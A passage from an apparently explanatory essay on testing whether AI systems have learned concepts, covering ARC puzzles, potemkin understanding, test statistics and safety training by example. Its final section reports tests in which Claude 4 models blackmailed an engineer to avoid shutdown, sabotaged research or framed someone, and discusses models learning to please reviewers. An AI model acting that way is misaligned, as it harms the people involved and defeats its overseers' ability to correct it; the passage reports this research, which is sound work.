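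This reasonably answers critics who said symbolic models search far more rules than a person could consider. But a neural network now suggests the rules, so the symbolic part explains how people choose between ideas, not where the ideas come from. The comparison also uses off-the-shelf language models, whereas Loo and colleagues got their close fit by training one on human answers.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

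François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, tests whether a system can find a new rule from even fewer examples. Each task shows usually two to five pairs of grids with coloured cells, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver gets one more input grid and has to produce the output exactly. The rule might be to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. Tasks assume little beyond basic knowledge of objects, counting and geometry.

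Machines did badly at this for several years. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 was still far behind people on ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles grouped under 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The best entry in a 2024 competition on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, scored about 54%. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 88% at high effort on a different set of tasks. People average 64% on a public set that is somewhat easier than the competition's.

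The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format but harder rules. The released o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. People who took the test averaged about 60%, although at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. These scores are strong evidence that current systems can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

ARC-AGI-3 provides no worked examples. It puts the solver in an environment like a small video game, and the solver has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the environment)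 and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

A solver in ARC-AGI-3, like the learner who had to choose which devices to ask about, needs to choose useful experiments. It also needs to remember the results, because it can't use a forgotten result to rule out any hypotheses. This may be why the harness makes so much difference. If so, the score measures the model and its harness together, and may not carry over to another product that uses the same model.

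### The intended rule or a shortcut

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state a rule along with each answer on ConceptARC's 480 test grids. The models received the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour. The researchers then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

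In one task, the solver should return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fit all the examples and also gave the correct output. But the numbers were arbitrary labels for colours, so a different numbering could have changed the answer.

With tools for running code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures, which contain no numbers to sort, so some of the difference may come from what the models were shown rather than how they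 reason.

Accuracy could also underestimate what the models understood. When o3 received pictures instead of numbers, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but solved only 29% correctly. It often misjudged the grid's size, so it could find the rule and still fail to apply it.

Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". This leaves the puzzles unchanged, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. Punctuation may also be harder for a model to process as a grid. Either way, the model's ability to use a rule depended on an irrelevant detail of presentation.

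Mistakes provide evidence of how a person or model reasoned, even when neither states a rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, start with a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 task and ask a language model to change a few lines so that it produces a particular wrong answer. They run each altered program and keep those that reproduce the answer, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. The programs matched 49% of people's wrong attempts, excluding slips and blank answers, and 52% to 63% of the wrong answers from two recent models.

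In the task about the least common shape, the most frequent human mistake matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Programs that reproduced human mistakes were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% shorter when the same method had to reproduce correct answers. The models' mistakes also matched simpler rules, especially when the models had less time to reason. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both tend to settle for a rule that is good enough.

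A few of the mistakes were not really failures to learn, because the examples fitted more than one rule and the solver chose a different one from the designer. In 1.7% of the human attempts that the method could match, the program fitted every example and differed from the official rule only on the test grid.

These results are somewhat encouraging for symbolic theorists, since short programs describe many of the mistakes made by both people and networks. But the method fits programs to answers already given, and often more than one program fits, so a match doesn't show that anyone had that program in mind. The method also leaves about half of the human mistakes unexplained. And although people and models make similar kinds of mistakes, they tend to do badly on different tasks.

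One correct answer is also weak evidence that a solver will keep applying the same rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have got all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it seems to have grasped some rules fully. In many other puzzles it probably had a partial rule, or had the right rule but applied it inconsistently. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid, and worst on counting and on judging whether things are the same or different. The researchers tested only models whose weights are public, and the strongest commercial models may be more consistent. But Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in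 *PotARCin*, found that GPT-5.4 and four other strong models did much worse when they also had to use a rule in other ways, such as repairing a faulty example.

Three examples may be too few for some learners. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the examples from all the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids and got all ten right in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 77% of the grids and got all ten right in 58% of the puzzles, more than any of the large models had managed with three. This suggests that a teacher whose learner applies a rule unevenly should try more examples before deciding that it can't learn the concept. It doesn't show that the small network is the better learner, because the large models did not get the extra examples.

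## Testing whether the concept has been acquired

Saying that a system has "learned the concept" can mean that it labels new cases correctly, that it worked out the rule from examples, or that it will still have the rule tomorrow. Wu, whose earlier puzzle involved devices with triggers and shields, separates five such claims because good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this leaves open |
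|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The system recognises the same thing in different presentations, and its own processing uses the relevant information | Whether it can learn to tell new things apart |
| Application | It gets new cases right, or someone has shown how its procedure works and why it is correct | Whether it could have found the rule itself |
| Acquisition from a specification | It repeatedly takes in complete new rules and applies them | Whether it can find a rule from examples |
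| Acquisition from observations | It repeatedly finds new rules from examples that settle them | Whether it would choose informative examples |
| Retention and reuse | It still applies the rule after a stated interruption | Whether it keeps the rule for longer or in other conditions |

These claims can't be ranked on a single scale, because one system may keep a map for years without being able to draw one, while another may draw an accurate map but lose it when somebody clears its memory.

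Wu uses an example about maps to argue that applying a concept perfectly does not show that a system has acquired it. Two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same program for finding routes. For each of the fifteen pairs of places, a tester can ask whether a passage connects them, whether one can reach the other at all, and which route is shortest. Both systems answer every question correctly, including questions the mapmaker never considered. The tester then gives each system a full report of which passages exist in a different town. One system draws a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. No question about the first town could have revealed this difference, because both systems give the same answers to all of them.

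The argument proves only that being able to apply rules doesn't guarantee being able to learn them. It doesn't show that any real model resembles the system with the old map, and Wu accepts that other evidence, such as how a model was built, may make it likely that a model can do both. In practice, a tester who wants to know whether a system can learn rules has to give it new ones to learn.

Testers also don't have to try every case if they know how a system works. Suppose the route program visits the starting place, then every place one passage away, then every place two passages away, and so on. The first time it reaches a place, it must have come by a shortest route. This proves that, if the map is accurate, the program will answer every question about shortest routes correctly. People rarely understand a neural network this well, so they mostly have to rely on tests.

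### Exams made for people

A teacher can usually find out whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people and may not work for models. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to every string that uses the concept correctly, according to that interpretation, and 0 to every other string. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, including their misunderstandings. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

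if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose a haiku is any poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, and people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any three-line poem. A teacher can detect both mistakes by asking whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku, since only someone with the correct interpretation will say no. But a model might have a third misunderstanding, such as rejecting every poem about machinery. It would pass this test but wrongly reject a valid haiku about a machine. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake villages in the story about Catherine the Great's minister.

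An exam made for people is therefore valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. If models also misunderstand a concept in a way that people don't, the exam is inadequate, just as the seventh criterion made the three chosen devices inadequate.

To look for potemkins, the paper asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. It treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to use each concept to classify examples, generate an example that met certain conditions, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

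The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing. The classification figure is easy to misread, because the researchers doubled it so that a model that guessed would score 1:

0.55 = 2 × (1 − accuracy), so accuracy = 72.5%

The paper describes doubling for classification only, so the models seem to have failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results harder to understand, and it halves all the figures, which gives 20% for these tasks. The standard errors support the 40% figure. Each model had at most 32 generation tasks, and with about 30 tasks and a failure rate of 0.40, the standard error should be √(0.4 × 0.6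 / 30), or about 0.09, which is what the paper reports.

The post's other main objection, that the paper has no human comparison, is stronger. The paper claims that these combinations of answers are unlike anything a person would give, but students do memorise definitions they can't apply. The paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. These are some evidence for the claim, but they don't show how often people who can recite a definition make mistakes on the same tasks.

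Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a longer exam, in which a model had to answer some classification questions as well as give the definition. This only modestly improved its chance of getting ten further questions right. That is a demanding standard, though, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

They then tested whether models agreed with themselves by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only 2% (the paper again reports double these figures). Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent about its own examples and still use a concept badly.

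### Later models and recoverable failures

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may do better. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold tested newer models in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026), using 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. A program made the false versions by deleting a phrase or swapping words. For example, it removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter.

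| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% |

Any test of a concept needs both members and non-members, with a separate score for each. On false definitions alone, GPT-5.2 would have seemed to know the vocabulary very well, but a program that rejected every definition would have scored even higher on that half of the test and averaged 50% overall.

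It is less clear that GPT-5.2 failed to understand the terms. Ejaz and colleagues examined 50 correct definitions that it rejected with reasoning on, and judged its criticism accurate in 62% of cases but its standard too strict. Their published prompt also has a space for the definition but not for the term. If the models were not given the term, it was reasonable for them to judge many definitions incomplete.

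Some studies describe the gap between stating a concept and using it as a basic defect. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models explain a procedure and carry it out through separate, uncoordinated pathways. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) gave models problems about firms competing for customers. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out only once in 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it carried out a correct strategy as often as it described one, though only 25.9% of the time.

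If the pathways were separate, a hint should not help much. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. It is explicit when a model recognises a belief, and applied when the model uses the belief to predict or judge what someone does. A story like those in their main test might have a woman pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The explicit question is whether she knows the milk is sour. The applied questions are whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable.

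Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model must have been making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. In the researchers' review of errors, models often based their predictions on information the character didn't have, which suggests that this was the mistake.

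Much of this turned out to be recoverable:

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Behaviour questions right |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| A brief round of training on an answered question from the same group of scenarios | 37.1% |
| A reminder about the character's mental state | 63.2% |
| The same answered question, placed in the prompt | 66.0% |
| The reminder and the training together | 69.7% |

The best combination closed about 41 percentage points of the 70.5-point gap between recognition and prediction, and the reminder alone closed 34. So the model could often use the belief when something in the prompt drew attention to it. But the answered question in the prompt lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, from 26.2% to 14.0%. With the best combination, its average accuracy on both kinds of applied question was still only 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

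On another test, about how beliefs change over time, the models scored 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5% even with a table of everyone's mental states, so they had trouble reasoning about the beliefs as well as noticing them. Saxena and colleagues caution that recovery doesn't prove the knowledge was already in the model, since the answered questions may supply relevant facts, and that a failure to recover doesn't prove an inability. They used only multiple-choice questions and three fairly small models, so the size of the gap in the strongest current systems is unknown. Their results still give testers a good reason to try a reminder and a few examples before concluding that a model lacks a concept.

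Another way to help the model is to have it write out a procedure for an ordinary program to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this avoids the problem of models that describe a correct algorithm but cannot follow it. A tester should then credit any success to the model and the program together.

### Changed cases and shifted cases

Near misses are as useful for testing a concept as for teaching it. A system that has learned a limit of 1.5 metres should give different verdicts on two descriptions that differ only in whether a car passes a pedestrian at 1.6 metres or 1.4. It should give the same verdict if only the colour of the pedestrian's coat differs. These pairs are contrast cases, and linguists test knowledge of grammar with similar pairs of sentences.

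A pair should count as correct only when both verdicts are right. In pairs like the one about distance, a system that always answers "unsafe" gets half of the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs. A system that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, wrote 500 problems about family relationships in two versions. One version of a problem states that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, and the model has to say what Julia is to Eric. The other version first explains that "nuk(x,y)" means that x is a parent of y and "wug(x,y)" means that they are siblings, then states the same facts in those terms. The change should make no difference, since Julia is Eric's aunt in both. Pashby tested the models without reasoning, and again with a separate reasoning stage of up to 512 tokens (a token is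 a word or part of one).

| Model | Familiar words | Invented words | Familiar words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without reasoning, every model did worse with the invented words, even though the prompt defined them. In Wu's terms, the models were less reliable at acquiring a word from a specification than at applying one they already had. The gap nearly disappeared when the models could reason, so it doesn't show that they couldn't combine the relations. The longer prompts may also explain some of the gap. For Qwen3.8-27B, part of it also comes from answers such as "grandchild" instead of "grandson", which Pashby counted as wrong because they weren't on the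 accepted list.

Shifted cases come from a different source, such as another city, season or kind of camera. Many things differ at once, so a tester can't tell from a failure which one caused it, but shifted cases include differences that nobody thought to change deliberately. People have to label them afresh, because the correct verdict may differ too. A tester also needs to check whether the system perceived the case correctly. For example, o3's low score on grid puzzles shown as pictures was partly due to trouble seeing the grid, which more examples of the rule probably wouldn't have fixed.

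### Asking for the rule

Asking a system to state its rule can expose a shortcut before any test case does. In one of Beger and colleagues' puzzles, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the test grid. Reading the rule was enough to see why it failed and which other grids would cause trouble.

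A stated rule is useful evidence only if the system follows it. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules matched their output grids in more than 90% of the cases they checked, whether the grids were right or wrong. For any concept, a tester can check whether the system follows its rule by having another person apply the rule to the test cases and comparing that person's verdicts with the system's. If the verdicts often differ, the tester can learn little from the rule about how the system decides. Reviewing only the stated rule is roughly equivalent to the test Mancoridis and colleagues ran with definitions, which models can pass while still failing to use the concept.

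### Readable signals and used signals

A researcher with access to a network's internal values can also look for the concept there, usually with a probe, a small model like the ones Schwalbe trained to detect eyes. A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could probably tell day from night in almost any network that processes street scenes, because brightness affects many of the values. The time of day might still have no effect on whether the network brakes.

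To find out whether the network uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes accordingly. Wu discusses a 2023 example in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal values. When the researchers altered those values to represent a different position, the network's predictions of legal moves changed too, even for positions that cannot occur in ordinary play. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board.

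The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the result as evidence that language models build models of the world. Wu thinks this conclusion is justified for positions in Othello, which is a case of application. The result gives no evidence that the finished network could work out the rules of another game by watching it.

A causal test can also reveal the procedure a network uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They found that the network represented the numbers as waves and combined the waves, and that disabling the relevant parts changed its performance as this account predicted. Such a result is a reason to trust the network on untested sums, as the proof about the route program is for untested routes, though it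 is less conclusive than the proof.

Interventions also have limits. Researchers at Anthropic found a signal in one of their models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and amplifying it changed what the model wrote. But Wu points out that an amplified signal may be far outside its normal range, so the effect may not show what the signal does in ordinary use. A sensible control is to change an unrelated signal by the same amount and check that it doesn't have the same effect.

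### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system labels n independent random cases without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no mistakes on 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A system that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 without a mistake only 4.9% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. If the system makes one mistake, a tester needs 473 cases instead of about 300 to keep the bound at 1%.

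The bound applies only to cases from the same source. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly argue that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of them, but that this guarantees nothing about other tasks. The bound is also much weaker for any rare group. If 1% of the recordings show wheelchair users, 300 random recordings will include about three of them, and three successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% for that group. Ten versions each of thirty recordings don't count as 300 independent cases, because the system may fail or succeed on all ten versions of a recording together.

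Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose a team builds fourteen versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 new cases. There is about an even chance that at least one version makes no mistakes. If the team reports only that version, its perfect score no longer justifies 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

### A test plan for "unsafe pass"

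Suppose a company has given a language model 40 labelled descriptions of cars passing pedestrians, and says the model has learned the concept "unsafe pass". The intended rule, using illustrative figures, is that a pass is unsafe if the car comes closer than 1.5 metres at up to 30 km/h, or closer than 2 metres at higher speeds. The testers know this rule, but the model has seen only the examples. Before testing, the testers write down what score would count as success on each test.

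They start with 300 safe passes and 300 unsafe ones, drawn at random from the same records as the examples, and score the two groups separately. They then write 100 pairs of contrast cases. In some pairs the verdict should change, as when the speed of a pass at 1.7 metres changes from 25 to 35 km/h. In others only the weather or the pedestrian's clothes change, and the verdict should stay the same. For shifted cases, they use descriptions from another city, written by other people, with extra cases involving wheelchair users and children.

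Next, the testers ask the model for its rule, and someone who hasn't seen its verdicts applies that rule to the same cases. They then ask the model to plan short journeys, without mentioning safety, and check whether the plans include unsafe passes. To test acquisition, they state a new set of limits to one copy of the model and give another copy only examples of a different set. They repeat this with several sets, since one success could be luck. Finally, they start a new conversation without the original examples and repeat some of the first test. If they have access to the model's internal values, they can also look for a signal for distance and alter it.

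| Result | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Good on one group of random cases and poor on the other | The model leans towards one verdict | Check whether its limit is too strict or too loose |
| Good on random cases, poor on contrast cases | It relies on something that usually goes with the right verdict | Add near misses to the examples |
| Good on both, poor on shifted cases | It has the concept only for the original conditions, or misreads the new descriptions | Check what it took in, then add examples from the new source |
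| States the right rule, gives wrong verdicts | It has the definition but doesn't apply it reliably | Allow more reasoning, or let a program do the comparison |
| Gives the right verdicts, states a different rule | It may be following a rival rule, or describing its own badly | Test cases on which the two rules disagree |
| Gives the right verdicts, plans unsafe passes | It recognises unsafe passes but doesn't use the concept without a prompt | Add a reminder and test the plans again |
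| Learns new limits when told, but not from examples | It can acquire this kind of rule from a specification only | State future changes to the rule explicitly |
| Good until the new conversation | It depended on the examples in the prompt | Supply them every time, or train the model on them |
| A probe finds distance, but altering the signal has no effect | The information is there, but the model may not use that signal | Look for other signals, and rely on the contrast cases meanwhile |
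| Good on everything | It can apply, learn and keep rules of this kind in the conditions tested | State those conditions and the error bound for each source of cases |

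## Safety requirements taught through example judgements

Whether a pass is unsafe depends on distance and speed, which can be measured. Developers of language models also have to teach requirements that nobody has reduced to measurable quantities, such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" and "do only what you are authorised to do". They rely heavily on example judgements. Someone writes a good response to a request, or picks the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the good ones more likely.

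### Pointing to a concept the model may already have

A model might need only a few examples to learn a safety requirement if it already has most of the concept. Much of what people have written is in its training data, including many descriptions of harm, permission and blame. On the hopeful view, the model has already grouped these into something like human categories, and the labels only have to indicate which category the developers mean. Alignment researchers have imagined a program that explores a simulated world on its own, learns a lot about bridges, and then needs only a few labelled examples to learn what a good bridge is.

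Example judgements may teach a model the wrong category. Suppose a developer trains a model on responses that reviewers approved. These responses fit the rule "helpful and harmless", but they also fit "whatever reviewers approve". The second rule more accurately describes how the examples were selected, and more examples from the same reviewers will never refute it. The two rules give different answers when a response is wrong but persuasive enough for reviewers to approve. A model that knows more about the world, including the reviewers, may be more likely to find the second rule, so general knowledge doesn't solve the problem by itself.

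In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong says that extending concepts to new situations is at the very centre of AI alignment. Some extensions are trivial, such as recognising a car in a slightly different colour. Others involve such large changes in how one describes the world that the right answer is unclear. He connects this with AI researcher Nate Soares's worry that at some point a system's capabilities may generalise much more easily than its goals.

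### Licensed pilots and experienced pilots

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a write-up on LessWrong, questions whether labelled examples can safely extend a concept to situations that people don't understand. It responds to a problem from the Alignment Research Center in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. People want to know whether the diamond is still there, even when the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow. A second program, the reporter, reads the system's internal state and answers yes or no. People can label only the easy cases, so the reporter has to learn from those.

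Let T be the cases where the right answer is yes, E the easy cases, and B the cases where the reporter answers yes. The write-up requires that

B ⊆ T and B ⊄ E

The first condition guarantees safety by requiring that the reporter never output yes when the correct answer is no. The second requires it to generalise to at least one case outside the easy set. Its new yes answers are then certain to be correct, so people can add them to the easy set and train another reporter on the larger set. If they can always find a suitable predictor for the next round, the process can continue until it covers every case.

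This is suspicious, according to the write-up, because some of those cases would lead people to revise the concept itself. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably extend the distinction in several ways, and they chose between them according to their goals. One commenter supposes that every earlier pilot had been both licensed and experienced, or neither. In that case "licensed" and "experienced" fit all the examples equally well. An organiser might go by the licence if the concern was insurance, or by experience if it was accidents. The labels don't show which of these matters, so a reporter would need to know something else about the organisers to be guaranteed to get the new pilot right.

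The commenter suggests that a system could detect when having a licence no longer goes with having experience, and decline to answer. That would be good advice at the paragliding event, but the reply in the discussion is that every new case differs from the old ones in some way, and a system must identify which differences matter to people. Suppose a surgical robot has learned that a dog stays healthy when the robot moves or turns it. The robot might classify replacing the dog with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, as another harmless geometrical change. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirror-image dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth.

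The write-up acknowledges that it has no formal proof of impossibility, and its commenters found several weaknesses. Repeating the process cannot add information that was not in the original labels and sensor data. It only seems to because the reporter's answers count as certain. If each new answer is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 of them are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Improvement in every round also doesn't guarantee a large improvement overall. For example, an essay classifier could improve forever by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end each time. Another commenter objects that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers but ends with ambiguous ones, which its own definitions should exclude.

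Another reply is that a reporter may answer "ambiguous". A planner can then choose a plan that clearly leaves the diamond in the vault, much as a driver who cannot tell what is in the road can slow down. This works when there is a clear alternative and the system recognises the ambiguity.

These objections defeat the claim that safe generalisation leads to an all-knowing reporter. But verdicts on easy cases still can't show which extension people want, so that information has to come from somewhere else. The write-up assumes that its examples contain nothing about values and asks where the information could come from. For a language model, one obvious source is its original training text, in which people explain at length what licences are for. But that text also contains many conflicting ideas about how to behave, so developers still have to get the model to use the right ones.

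### Agreement through shared practice

People usually agree about cases like the visiting pilot. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, explain this with Wittgenstein's account of rules, in which people agree because they share similar training and a way of life. Psychological, social and cultural factors affect how people follow a rule, even in mathematics. On this account, machines apply formal instructions without those influences, so even a carefully written instruction can produce unexpected results. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya define alignment as agreement in what people and machines do, leaving aside whether machines share human values or have mental states.

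They discuss two common ways to repair an instruction. For example, an AI system told to store as many oranges as possible might squeeze them flat. Engineers can list what they forbid, such as squeezing, or list everything they want, including that the juice should stay inside the fruit. Neither list can be complete, and people from different backgrounds may interpret the same item differently. They therefore recommend training on commands together with many examples of people carrying them out in different situations, plus information about those people. The system could watch others, or it could act and have its actions judged "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". A third option is to train separate systems for different groups.

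It seems wise to record who gave each verdict, as it did with the three judges of the devices. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya cite the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide survey about whom self-driving cars should spare in unavoidable collisions. Respondents in one group of countries had a stronger preference for sparing women, so a car trained only on their verdicts might surprise people elsewhere.

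Even varied examples don't settle what to do in a situation that nobody has faced. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya describe a chess player who has one minute per move, accidentally knocks over some pieces and puts them back. Officials can make a rule afterwards about whether that time counts, but until they do, there is no standard by which an answer is mistaken. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya accept that their proposals can't remove this difficulty, and hope that a system trained on varied people would at least handle new cases as those people tend to.

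Their contrast between people and machines fits a calculator better than a chatbot, whose training text is full of cultural influences. They also recommend that trainers not explain their verdicts, because an explanation adds language that a machine might misinterpret. One developer has since published results that count against this recommendation.

### Correct conduct, with and without reasons

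*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the safety training of its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, the Claude 4 models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests, called honeypots, give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The main measure of misconduct comes from three honeypots, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

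Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the honeypots the model acts on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model relies on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is a failed contrast case, since the AI's name should not affect whether sabotage is acceptable.

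They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios very similar to the tests. A language model had removed any in which the assistant took the unethical option. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training Sonnet 4 on these responses, which tended to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of responses cut misconduct to about 3%.

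| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Correct conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, a user described a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, but the assistant itself was never tempted. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to interrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing immediate action only where it is easy to reverse.

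Kutasov and colleagues describe this set as 28 times more efficient, apparently compared with the 85-million-token set. It used only a tenth as much text as the 30-million-token set, which had left misconduct at about 3%. They also write in their introduction that the advice reduced misconduct to zero, but their later figures imply about 1%.

To produce the advice, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it, wrote a response, and then rewrote the response while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas raised misconduct to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%, close to the original 22%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on how well the final responses expressed the constitution.

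Training on the transcripts that resembled the tests lowered misconduct in the honeypots but not on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misconduct. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on artificial honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such honeypots. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

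A learner could fit all those transcripts with the rule "decline the unethical option in scenarios built like this one", and more transcripts of the same kind would not eliminate that possibility. They would also spoil the honeypots as a test, because a good score would no longer be much evidence of how the learner behaves in other situations. The advice was so unlike the honeypots that a narrow rule about the advice's form would have been useless in the honeypots, so the improvement must have come from something more general.

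### Constitution documents and stories

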